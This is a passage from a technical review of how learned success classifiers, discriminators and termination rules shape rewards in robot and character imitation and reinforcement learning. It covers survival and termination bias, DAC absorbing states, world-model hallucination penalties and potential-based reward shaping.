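The Φ terms cancel from one step to the next, so bad demonstrations can misdirect the agent's exploration without changing which policy is best. This holds only if the algorithm adds Φ back when it chooses an action. In a simulated peg-insertion task, some demonstrations lifted the peg too high and others pushed it away from the best path, but the agent still learned the best policy. GAIL failed on this task even with good demonstrations, so we can learn little about the effect of data quality from its failure with the bad ones. The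 method also depends on a correct task reward, which engineers often lack when they turn to a learned evaluator.

### Wrong labels

GAIL labels the arm's rollouts as negatives even when they succeed. Once the arm can open the drawer, its successful rollouts differ from the demonstrations mostly in irrelevant ways, so the evaluator relies on those differences even more. TRAIL therefore ends successful attempts early.

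*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* measured the harm from labelling successful rollouts as negatives in a grid world. With about 2,000 demonstrations of instructions such as "go to the yellow key", GAIL succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for behavioural cloning. Removing the successful rollouts from the negatives raised GAIL's success rate to 99.5%. With 64 times as many demonstrations, the same change raised it only from 98.7% to 99.7%, so the wrong labels did most harm when data was scarce. On the hardest level, where the agent had to put one object next to another, the change raised success from 26.9% to only 66.7% with the smallest dataset, so something else was evidently limiting the agent too.

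An earlier method, AGILE, removes likely successes from the negatives without using the true reward, by leaving out the states that the reward model scores highest. But this could also leave out states that the model wrongly scores highly, which are the kind that should be in the negatives.

Demonstrations can have wrong labels too. The first half of a good demonstration may look like the first half of a failed rollout. When the grid-world researchers added unfinished demonstrations as positive examples (and unfinished rollouts as negatives), GAIL's success rate fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on the "go to" level and from 94.9% to 85.0% on the hardest level. They then used unfinished demonstrations as negatives for an extra discriminator that detects whether the task is finished. Combined with their method of swapping instructions, this raised success on the "go to" level from 90.3% to 98.9% with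 the smallest dataset.

Some recordings run on after the task is done. Suppose a drawer is fully open at frame 60 of a 100-frame demonstration. The progress label t/T gives the open drawer 0.6 at frame 60 and 1.0 at frame 100, although nothing has changed. If only the last frame counts as a success, the 40 frames before it are labeled "not done" even though the drawer is open. A model trained on many such recordings may score a finished task too low, or learn to signal success only after whatever operators do just before they stop recording.

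*Event2Reward* (2026) avoids this by measuring progress only up to the moment of accepted completion:

y_t = (u_t − u_b) / (u_S − u_b)

Here u is time in the video, b is the first usable frame and S is the frame at which the task counts as complete. The researchers discard everything after S, so the open drawer at frame 60 gets a label of 1, but someone still has to identify S correctly.

Even with the right ending, a label based on time depends on the demonstrator's pace. *SARM* (2025) gives the example of folding shirts, where one person may flatten the shirt quickly and fold it slowly, and another may do the reverse. The same fully flattened shirt can therefore get progress labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If half the examples were labeled 0.2 and half 0.8, a model that predicted the average would give the shirt 0.5, which matches neither label. The model could also reduce its error by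 using clues to the operator's pace, which may not be informative when a robot does the folding.

SARM addresses this by dividing each recording into subtasks and letting progress rise with time only within each one. One part of the model predicts the current subtask, and another predicts progress within it. A slow fold therefore no longer lowers the score for flattening, but time still counts as progress within a subtask. Liang, Lin and colleagues add that any mistake in dividing the recording carries over into the labels.

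### Physically wrong references

A simulated humanoid that learns from motion capture usually earns reward for staying close to a recorded movement. The recording is reference data, so an error in it becomes an error in the reward, even when the reward formula is hand-written. Small errors matter most where a hand touches an object.

*PhysHOI* (2023) trains humanoids to handle objects. In one recording of a basketball rebound, the ball was always under the hand, and the trained humanoid did not learn to grasp it firmly. *InterMimic* (2025) found that wrong hand positions in motion capture made the PhysHOI method lose track of a movement sooner. InterMimic's policies could correct some of these errors, including hands that floated near an object without touching it.

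This tolerance has limits. References reconstructed from ordinary video can be much noisier. *Recovering Physically Plausible Human-Object Interactions from Monocular Videos* (2026) reports that a pretrained InterMimic policy typically failed on them immediately because contacts were unstable or missing. In other cases, the policy followed part of the sequence by using an unnatural grip that differed from the person's grip in the video. The paper's own method did better, partly because it updates the reference during training.

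Engineers can also make the reward less strict about the parts of the reference they trust least. *PiHand* (2026) estimates from the motion-capture geometry which parts of a hand are touching the object, and these estimates are noisy. Its penalty for each part of the hand is:

max(ĉ − c, 0)

The value ĉ is 1 if the reference shows contact, and c is 1 if the simulated hand is making contact. The penalty is 1 for a missed contact and 0 for an extra one. The researchers chose this because penalising extra contacts would push the policy away from plausible grasps. The formula doesn't help when the reference shows a contact that never happened, since the policy is still penalised for leaving it out.

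A more thorough approach is to repair the recording in a physics simulator. In *The Last Mile to Production Readiness*, Tao, Liu and Ling (2025) identify four common faults in motion captured from video: floating bodies, body parts that pass through each other, missing or badly timed contacts with objects, and feet that slide along the ground. They train a simulated character to follow the faulty recording, and the simulator's gravity, friction and collisions prevent the character from reproducing many of these faults.

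The character has to be free to depart from the recording where the recording is wrong. The usual half-metre limit is too strict for this, so Tao and colleagues replace each joint's distance from the reference, d, with:

d′ = max(d − 3ρ, 0)

The quantity ρ is how deeply bodies or limbs overlap in the reference. If an arm sinks 0.05 m into the chest in the reference and a joint is 0.6 m from its reference position, d′ is 0.45 m and the attempt continues. The reward uses the same adjusted distance. The limit loosens only where body parts overlap, so a sliding foot alone wouldn't change it. The method only partly fixes contacts with objects, needs a new policy for every clip and assumes the recording is broadly sound.

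*PARC* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to keep errors from building up when a model trains on its own output. The researchers first trained a motion generator on about 14 minutes of parkour recordings and used it to produce movements for new terrain. A simulated character then tried to follow each movement. If it reached the end, the researchers added the character's version to the training data. They then trained the generator on the larger dataset and repeated the process.

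The researchers measured the share of frames with jerkier movement than anything in the original recordings. It was 10.7% for the first generator and 4.4% for the second, which trained on corrected movements. A version trained on uncorrected movements had 18.7%, and its characters sometimes changed direction in mid-air. They passed through the terrain slightly less than the second generator's characters did, probably because the researchers had filtered the training data for that fault. Such a filter removes only the faults it measures, while a simulator enforces many physical constraints at once.

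Simulation can also remove good data. If the character isn't yet skilled enough to follow a difficult but realistic movement, the movement never enters the dataset. In a test, the first tracking policy completed 27% of the movements from its generator, compared with 68% for the fourth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural behaviour can still get through. *InterReal* (2026) applies a similar check to human movements adapted for a humanoid robot, running them in a simulator before using them to train a policy. Neither check can detect a physically possible movement that does the wrong task, such as pulling open the upper drawer.

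### Missing failures

Suppose every success in a classifier's training set shows the middle drawer open, and every failure shows all the drawers closed. The rules "the middle drawer is open" and "some drawer is open" both classify every example correctly, so the training loss doesn't favor the right one. More successful demonstrations wouldn't change this. The classifier needs negative examples in which the wrong drawer is open, or enough knowledge from earlier training to connect the words "middle drawer" with the right part of the image. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

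Developers can create examples of failure by editing or relabelling successful videos, or by disturbing a robot in simulation until it fails. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that an evaluator trained on disturbed runs may learn to detect signs of the disturbance rather than the failure. Real failures include subtle problems of quality and safety that manufactured ones often lack. The RoboMIND collection contains about 5,000 real failures by robots under human control, with their causes labelled. Failures from a robot's own rollouts are closer to what an evaluator will be used on, but they cover only the current policy's mistakes, and further training changes the policy.

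## How do learned classifiers end or discount an episode?

A success classifier trained with only closed drawers as examples of failure may score the wrong open drawer as a success. The harm depends on how the training code uses the score. The code may end the attempt, turn the score into a reward, drop the attempt from the training data, or only reduce the attempt's reward.

### Stopping when the task looks done

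*World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained robot policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The predicted video doesn't include a signal that the task is finished, so a learned evaluator supplies one. A frozen vision-language model takes 32 frames spread evenly over the video so far, along with the question of whether the video shows the instructed task completed, and converts them into features. A small trainable network then converts the features into a probability of success.

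The training labels come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. A frame's label is 1 if the arm had finished the task by then and 0 otherwise. The examples include the policy's own attempts as well as demonstrations. Policy training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting image and instruction.
2. The evaluator scores the video after every action. An attempt ends when its score passes 0.5 or when it reaches the step limit.
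3. The score at that moment is the attempt's only reward.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts. If the result is positive, it makes the attempt's actions more likely, and if negative, less likely.

If one attempt scores 0.6 and the other seven average 0.3, every action in that attempt gets a credit of 0.3, the difference, including any clumsy ones. The algorithm compares whole attempts and has no value function, so the choice between update targets for termination and truncation doesn't arise. Anything that would have happened after the attempt stopped doesn't affect the credit.

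Xiao and colleagues chose a graded reward because pass-or-fail rewards give no guidance when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. A graded score can rank eight failures, but the ranking may reflect errors in the evaluator more than real progress, since the evaluator's labels only separate finished from unfinished. Stopping at the first score above 0.5 also narrows the range of rewards. An attempt whose score would have climbed to 0.95 may stop at 0.55, only 0.10 above a failure that reached the step limit with 0.45.

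The researchers tested thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.2 the evaluator caught every success, but a third of its detections were wrong. At 0.8 only 10% of its detections were wrong, but it missed 36% of the successes. At 0.5, the threshold they chose, it missed 7% of the successes and 13% of its detections were wrong. These percentages are consistent with a test of 14 successes and 26 failures. If so, the evaluator gave only two more correct answers at 0.5 than at 0.4 or 0.6.

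The evaluator also stops the robot when the policy runs after training. LIBERO normally ends an attempt as soon as the task is done, so it doesn't show what the policy would do next. In one example, the arm puts a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, then keeps moving and spoils the result. When the researchers made the original policy run to the step limit, its average success rate fell from about 75% to 63%. The World-Env policy scored 80% when the simulator ended attempts and 75% when the learned evaluator did. Its lead over the original policy was 5 points with the simulator ending attempts and 12 points without it, which suggests that stopping at the right time added about 7 points to the lead.

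Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer's predicted progress as the reward and its success probability to decide when to end an episode. Most operators moved the arm back towards its resting position before they stopped recording, so the researchers set a cut-off for each data source to label success. They placed it at the point where the task was complete in 90% of the recordings they had checked, typically 80–95% of the way through. They labelled every frame after the cut-off as a success and left the frames just before it out of the success loss because those are often ambiguous.

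In one online recipe, a physical robot arm has to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The episode ends when the estimated success probability passes 0.6. Each step before that carries a penalty of 1, partly offset by the progress estimate. The last step earns its progress estimate without the penalty, so it is the only step that can have a positive reward. If the probability hasn't passed 0.6 after 240 steps, the episode ends and a person resets the scene.

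In a longer task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Detecting success in the first stage changed the instruction instead of ending the episode. The penalty was 2 per step before the change and 1 afterwards, which gave the policy an incentive to move on even if the progress estimates were poor. A false positive in the first stage sent the arm to fetch the lid while the corn was still lying beside the pot. This often happened when the researchers used RoboReward and treated its top grade of 5 as success.

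On the bowl task, Robometer made 18 correct success detections and no false ones during training, while RoboReward made 6 correct and 45 false. Each evaluator scored a policy trained on its own rewards, so the counts come from different attempts. Robometer did make false detections on another task, where the same test often fired when an arm opened the wrong drawer.

### Stopping when the attempt looks bad

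A classifier that detects only success lets an attempt that can no longer succeed run to the step limit. SAFE instead predicts failure from the robot policy's internal features, using a small network trained on earlier rollouts labelled with their outcomes. In an illustration from the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, the failure score rises when a robot handling two shoes gets stuck on the second one, and the alarm goes off before the attempt has failed.

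SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from held-out examples. For example, to limit false alarms to about 5% of successful attempts, it sets the threshold so that about 95% of the successful calibration rollouts stay below it throughout. The threshold can vary with time, since a score that is normal early in an attempt may be worrying later.

Calibrating on successes controls how often the detector interrupts good attempts, but not how many failures it misses. It also assumes that future successes will resemble the calibration rollouts, which may not hold in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing. According to the survey, monitors of this type need refitting for each policy. Monitors that watch the robot from outside don't need this refitting. Sentinel, for example, uses a vision-language model to predict whether the robot will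 finish in time.

Engineers who wanted to use SAFE's alarm to end training episodes would also have to choose the final reward and decide whether to set the future value to zero.

In character animation, a discriminator can detect movement that no longer looks like the reference data. In *MaskAdapt*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one to tell a simulated humanoid's movements from motion capture. Its input is five consecutive transitions (changes from one state to the next), or about a sixth of a second of movement. This input includes the whole body even when the researchers hide some body parts from the policy, so the hidden parts still have to move realistically.

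An engineer using such a score to end episodes would probably average it over a longer window, because a brief stumble can lower it. Suppose the score D is normally 0.8, the humanoid takes 30 control steps per second, and the episode ends when the average over the last 30 steps drops below 0.3. A stumble that lowers D to 0.05 for three steps lowers the average only to about 0.73. If the humanoid falls and D stays at 0.05, the episode ends after 21 steps, or 0.7 seconds.

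The robot in *SEES* (2026) carries out household tasks in stages, such as putting a drumstick in a bowl and then taking the bowl to the fridge. The researchers added a termination head, a small output network, to a pretrained policy and trained the head to predict when a stage is complete. When the head signals completion, the robot ends its current motion and starts the next stage. If the head gives no signal before the step limit, the system records the stage as failed.

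For each task, the system then counts how often each stage blocks progress and builds a simulated practice task for the most frequent one, starting from states recorded just before it. The reward in this practice task comes from a short program written by a language model, not from the termination head. The program checks the simulator's exact state, and when it first confirms success, it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy therefore can't earn reward by exploiting the termination head's errors, although it could still exploit a mistake in the program.

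Errors in the head can still make the system practise the wrong skill. If the drumstick is in the bowl but the head gives no signal, the system may practise a skill that already works. If the signal comes too early, the robot moves on with the drumstick still on the counter, and the system may attribute the failure to a later stage. In the paper's example of storing leftovers, 46.8% of the failures occurred at the drumstick stage and 42.6% on the way to the fridge. Those shares fit 22 and 20 out of 47 failures, so reassigning two failures from the drumstick stage to the fridge stage would have changed which skill the system practised. Practice raised success at the drumstick stage from 56% to 72%, and on the whole task from 6% to 10%.

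### Discarding the less realistic half

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated cars that drive like humans. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim et al., 2022) trained simulated cars on recordings of real traffic made by Waymo's vehicles. Cars trained by behavioural cloning often crashed or left the road, so the researchers ran several copies of each simulation in parallel and regularly discarded the ones that looked least like real traffic.

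A discriminator learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving, using the road users and road layout within 20 metres of a car. The code runs 4 copies of the simulation during training and 16 during testing. Every two seconds, it rates each copy by adding up the discriminator's scores for the least realistic moment of each car the code controls. It then deletes the worse half of the copies and duplicates the rest.

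Half the copies are deleted whether they all contain good driving or all contain bad driving, since there is no fixed threshold. A deleted copy contributes nothing further but receives no penalty, and the policy trains on the copies that remain.

The table compares behavioural cloning with and without this pruning on two datasets. "Collisions" is the percentage of ten-second simulations in which a controlled car hit something. "Turn mismatch" is how much the mix of turns differs from that in the recordings, in thousandths, so lower is better.

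| Method | Collisions, Waymo's private data | Turn mismatch | Collisions, Waymo's open data | Turn mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 16.65% | 2.82 | 24.65% | 1.32 |
| With pruning | 1.84% | 5.28 | 4.94% | 5.84 |
| With pruning and preset routes | 1.80% | 1.24 | 4.86% | 2.82 |

Pruning cut collisions on the private data by a factor of nine and reduced time off the road from 2.16% to 0.35%, but the simulated cars made too few right turns. Another measure of diversity, the distance between the recording and the closest of 16 simulations, did not reveal this problem and changed only from 2.16 to 2.07 metres. A simulator can do well on this measure with only an occasional right turn, even if real drivers turn right much more often.

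At most eight of the sixteen original copies can survive the first cut, and by the fourth, eight seconds into the simulation, all the copies may descend from one of them. If right turns are harder to simulate well, each cut tends to remove more of them. Igl and colleagues therefore had a separate model choose each car's route at the start. Every copy uses the same routes, so pruning can affect only how the cars drive them.

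Preset routes brought the turn mismatch on the private data below its original level. On the open data it stayed above that level, although the estimates are uncertain. In simulations twice as long, at 20 seconds, adding preset routes to pruning raised collisions from 6.1% to 7.8%, so some of the trade-off remained. Pruning also ran during these tests, so the collision rates are for the policy and pruning together, and the policy might crash more often by itself.

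### Limiting reward for imagined successes

A world model can show a gripper closing around a banana when the same commands would make a real gripper miss. A success classifier may then judge the predicted video correctly and still reward an action that fails in reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch hallucination and gives two reasons why it gets worse. The world model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. The policy also changes during training and starts to choose actions that were rare in the world model's training data.

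Errors accumulate even in WoVR's own world model, where a standard measure of how different the predicted and real images look was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. A lack of failures in the training data adds to the problem. In World-Env, the final policy averaged 80% success when the world model's training data included the policy's own attempts, but 66% when the data contained only successful demonstrations.

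WoVR limits hallucination partly by shortening the imagined part of an attempt. Some rollouts start from recorded images taken near a critical moment, especially one where the current policy has failed. For example, if the policy usually misses a handle, it can practise the last few centimetres without the world model having to predict the whole approach first. The world model also keeps the attempt's first image as a fixed reference, which helps stop the scene from drifting.

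A reward model detects success in the predicted images, and the algorithm ignores all steps after the first success. It averages over the steps that are left in each rollout, so a step in a 50-step rollout gets four times the weight of a step in a 200-step rollout. This shifts training towards short rollouts, where the predictions have had less time to go wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also retrain the world model partway through. They trained the first version on 1,500 simulated LIBERO attempts by the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and then updated the world model using 1,000 attempts by the new policy. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that trains inside a world model without these protections reached 50.9% with the same number of attempts. That method's world model also made less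 accurate predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter rollouts or the retraining.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (*HaWMPO*, 2026) used a similar world model without retraining it, but trained a second evaluator to estimate how unreliable each predicted clip is. Its inputs are eight predicted frames, the actions that led to them, the current image and the first image of the attempt. To create training targets, the researchers gave the world model recorded actions and compared its predictions with the real camera footage. They measured visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality, scaled each from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and subtracted the average from 1 to get a hallucination score.

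During policy training there are no real frames to compare with, so the evaluator has to predict the score H. The reward R for each clip then becomes:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If R is 0.9 and H is 0.5, the reward falls to 0.765 with α = 0.3 and to 0.45 with α = 1. The attempt continues either way, so an unreliable clip can still provide some guidance.

The formula can't correct an imagined failure that would have succeeded in reality, because a reward of zero stays zero. The penalty also has no effect when every clip in a group of attempts has the same H, because HaWMPO rescales rewards by their average and spread within the group.

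Chen and colleagues tested the evaluator on 50 human-labelled clips. Given a hallucinated clip and a faithful one, it scored the hallucinated clip higher 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, presumably because a false prediction can look sharp. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target.

The penalty had mixed effects on the policies. With α = 0.3, it raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its goal tasks. A stronger penalty of α = 1 raised success on the goal tasks to 66.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers chose α separately for each group of tasks, although the goal result in its main comparison matches α = 0.3. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts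 and the researchers' version of WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Stopping the attempts that look good

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* restarts a training attempt soon after its score becomes high, to keep successes out of the discriminator's negative examples. Each extra second that a robot holds a lifted block would add more successes to those examples. Restarting early keeps success rare in the robot's data, so a lifted block remains a useful sign of expert behaviour.

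At each step, the code compares the discriminator's score with the median score of the attempt so far. If the score stays above the median for ten steps in a row, the attempt restarts. For example, if the median is 0.3 and the next ten scores are all 0.4, the attempt restarts, although the discriminator still classifies all ten images as the robot's. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have let the attempt continue. The relative rule can adapt as the discriminator's typical scores change during training.

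The rule detects improvement rather than success. If the score rose at every step from the start, the attempt would restart after 11 steps, perhaps before the arm had reached the block. This may be one reason the rule did worse than an ideal version in the researchers' tests.

"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared three stopping rules on simulated tasks in which an arm had to lift a cube, put it in a box or stack it on another cube. All three used ordinary GAIL, without TRAIL's constraining sets. One rule restarted every episode at step 50, one applied a ten-step test based on the median of the discriminator's scores, and one applied the same test to the true task reward. The true-reward rule clearly did best, but a robot that needs a learned reward wouldn't have access to the true one. The median rule reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed step could work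 very well after tuning, but no single step suited every task, and stacking was very sensitive to the choice.

Early stopping can't remove irrelevant differences that exist from the start. TRAIL combines early stopping with constraining sets, which target those differences. On a harder task that required inserting one object into another, TRAIL matched the human demonstrators, while GAIL with early stopping failed completely.

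## How does ending an episode change what the agent is rewarded for?

Ending an episode early also limits how much reward the agent can collect in it. If the training code treats the stop as a termination, all later reward counts as zero. The agent loses out if that later reward would have been positive overall, and benefits if it would have been negative.

Suppose the agent would earn the same reward r at every future step. The discounted total is:

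r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

If an agent receives a reward of r at every step and the episode never ends, its discounted return is r/(1 − γ), or 100r when γ = 0.99. Termination replaces this future return with zero. If r is 0.1, terminating therefore lowers the agent's return from that point by 10, and if r is −0.1, it raises it by 10. Termination thus acts as a penalty or a bonus, even when the reward code doesn't include one.

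When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward raises every episode's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. When the policy can affect the length, adding the constant can change which policy is best.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes survival bias, the incentive to prolong episodes when every step earns a positive reward, and termination bias, the incentive to end them quickly when every step earns a negative one.

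### Positive rewards and looping

Jena and colleagues illustrate how strong survival bias can be with an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R when the agent acts as the demonstrator would and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has copied the demonstrator up to the last step, it can finish, which earns R and ends the episode. It can also keep alternating forever between one step of doing something else and one step of copying the demonstrator. This earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618 and nearly 50R when γ = 0.99.

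*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a trained discriminator and three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal that ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The policy goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again and then to the goal.

Half of the demonstrator's steps go from s₁ to s₂, and so do half of the policy's, so the best discriminator gives that step a D of 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but only a quarter of the policy's, so its D is 2/3. The demonstrator never goes back from s₂ to s₁, so that step has a D of 0. With the reward −log(1 − D), the three steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The returns with γ = 0.99 are:

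- direct path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- path with one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent earns more by looping, even though the discriminator has classified every step as well as possible. (The paper prints base-10 logarithms, which make all the rewards smaller without changing their order.) Another loop would earn it even more. Finishing at once would be better only if the reward for the step to the goal were about 50 times the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂, but it is only 1.6 times as large. A γ below about 0.73 would also make the direct path better, but the agent would then largely ignore anything more than a few steps away.

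Retraining the discriminator raises the reward for finishing, but usually not enough to stop the policy from looping. If the policy loops without ever finishing, the step to the goal disappears from its rollouts and the reward for that step rises. But the step from s₁ to s₂ still makes up half of the rollouts and earns 0.69. For finishing to be worth more than looping, its reward would have to reach about 34.5, which requires a D within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Implementations usually cap the reward well below that.

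Survival bias can also make a poor evaluator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, which gave a reward of 0.69 at each step, and trained a simulated hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls. The robot scored around 1,000 on the task's true reward, about a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. It learned without demonstrations because falling ended the episode and cut off further reward, so it earned more by staying upright.

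### Negative rewards and quitting

With the reward log D, every step costs something, and an agent can cut its losses by ending the episode. Suppose an engineer adds a safety rule that terminates an attempt when the robot arm hits the cabinet frame. Opening the middle drawer takes 75 decisions, and the discriminator gives each of them a D of 0.9. Hitting the frame takes two decisions, each with a D of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

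- opening the drawer: −0.11 per decision, for a total of about −5.6
- hitting the frame: −2.30 per decision, for a total of about −4.6

The discriminator correctly gives both decisions in the crash much lower scores than any part of the good attempt, but the crash still has the higher return because it is so short.

The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but early in training it can be negative at nearly every step. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from a demonstrator. If the discriminator's output D is 0.1 at nearly every step, the agent receives a reward of about −2.20 each time, and it may learn to end episodes before it learns anything about the task.

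Termination bias helps when the only way to end an episode is to finish the task. Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5 and used log D as the reward in an empty grid world where the episode ended at the goal. The agent received a reward of −0.69 at every step and learned to reach the goal every time.

### A learned reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, known as DAC, replaces the zero after a termination with a learned reward. The code adds a step into an absorbing state to every demonstration and rollout that terminates. It represents this state with zeros and one extra number, set to 1, that marks the end. The discriminator trains on these added steps too, and its output determines the reward r_a for each step in the absorbing state. The return from the last real step T becomes:

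R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the added term is 99 times r_a. Training was much more stable when the value function learned this term through its usual updates than when the formula was used directly in the update target.

In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, so r_a is 0.69, and the other rewards are unchanged. The direct path reaches the absorbing state after two steps and has a return of 69.7. The path with one loop gets there after four steps and has a return of 69.0. Looping forever has a return of 34.8. Finishing promptly is now best, because each step in the absorbing state earns as much as the best step in the loop.

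Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two tasks with a simulated arm, using 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block against another. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no learned ending, the agent failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. The published DAC algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), so this comparison may have changed the reward formula as well as the ending. The researchers also tested the two-signed reward with and without a learned ending, and reported that this reward needs a learned ending to prevent early termination.

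### Several ways to end

Episodes can often end in failure as well as success. DAC represents all endings with the same absorbing state, so the agent receives the reward learned for success after a failure too. If that reward, r_a, is 0.69, reaching any ending is worth about 69. The discriminator can still distinguish a good last step from a bad one, but lowering its output D for that step from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the return by only 2.2.

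Jena and colleagues raised this objection and tested it in five grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the agent must reach a goal without touching lava, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

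| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. However, the researchers used their own version of DAC, which trained only on new rollouts, while the original also reuses old ones. Each percentage comes from 60 attempts by three trained agents, so the gap between 93% and 97% in GoToDoor means little.

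An engineer could give each kind of ending its own absorbing state if the software reports which kind occurred. Jena and colleagues proposed a simpler method that uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, without learning a reward for the ending. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative.

Their argument again uses an ideal discriminator, which now gives R for copying the demonstrator and −R for anything else. At the last step, finishing earns R. Looping earns −R, then R, then −R and so on, for a discounted total of −R/(1 + γ), which is always negative. Ending the episode some other way earns −R at that step and loses the later rewards for copying. Copying the demonstrator to the end is therefore best for any γ.

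A real discriminator does not start out ideal, and the neutral reward can fail badly when the task is mostly survival. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compares eight reward formulas on six simulated movement tasks. The table shows three of them, with scores scaled so that a score of about 1 matches the demonstrators' performance.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
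|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The choice of reward formula made little difference in HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose standard versions always run for a fixed number of steps. In the other four tasks, where the robot can end the episode early by falling or getting into a bad position, the neutral reward did much worse than the positive one. This fits the explanation that early negative rewards teach the agent to end the episode, although the experiment did not test that directly.

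A positive reward doesn't guarantee success either. The formula e^D is never below 1, yet agents trained with it scored about 0 on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect it gives too much reward to behaviour that looks nothing like the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues' much larger study found that the neutral formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents. The neutral formula's failures here therefore probably depend on other training choices too.

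### Two small tests for bias

A researcher who tests an imitation method only on hopping and walking may mistake survival bias for good imitation. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that expose the bias in either direction. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or leave the second state for a third one that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy is to keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

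The researchers gave each imitation method demonstrations from the best policy and trained it 15 times on each task. Two implementations of GAIL matched the demonstrator on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation did the reverse. Results reported for "GAIL" on tasks with variable episode lengths may therefore depend on the code library used. A method that ignored the demonstrations and always prolonged episodes would pass EarlyTerm+, so passing only one of the two tests is not evidence of imitation.

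A method that learned from comparisons varied between random and perfect performance on both tasks. It compared clips of equal length, and in these tasks all such clips have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore contained no information, and the reward model kept its random starting values. The agent sometimes did well because those values happened to have the right sign.

### Reward shaping and the last step

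Engineers often add rewards to guide an agent before it can finish a task, which is called reward shaping. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote an early case in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. As a result, it rode in circles near the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, which Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti later used with imperfect demonstrations. In its basic form, each state s has a potential Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

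F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other extra reward may change it unless the engineer can assume more about the task. If Φ is higher nearer the goal, the cyclist gains reward when approaching it and loses that reward when moving away. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem rules out raising the total by looping.

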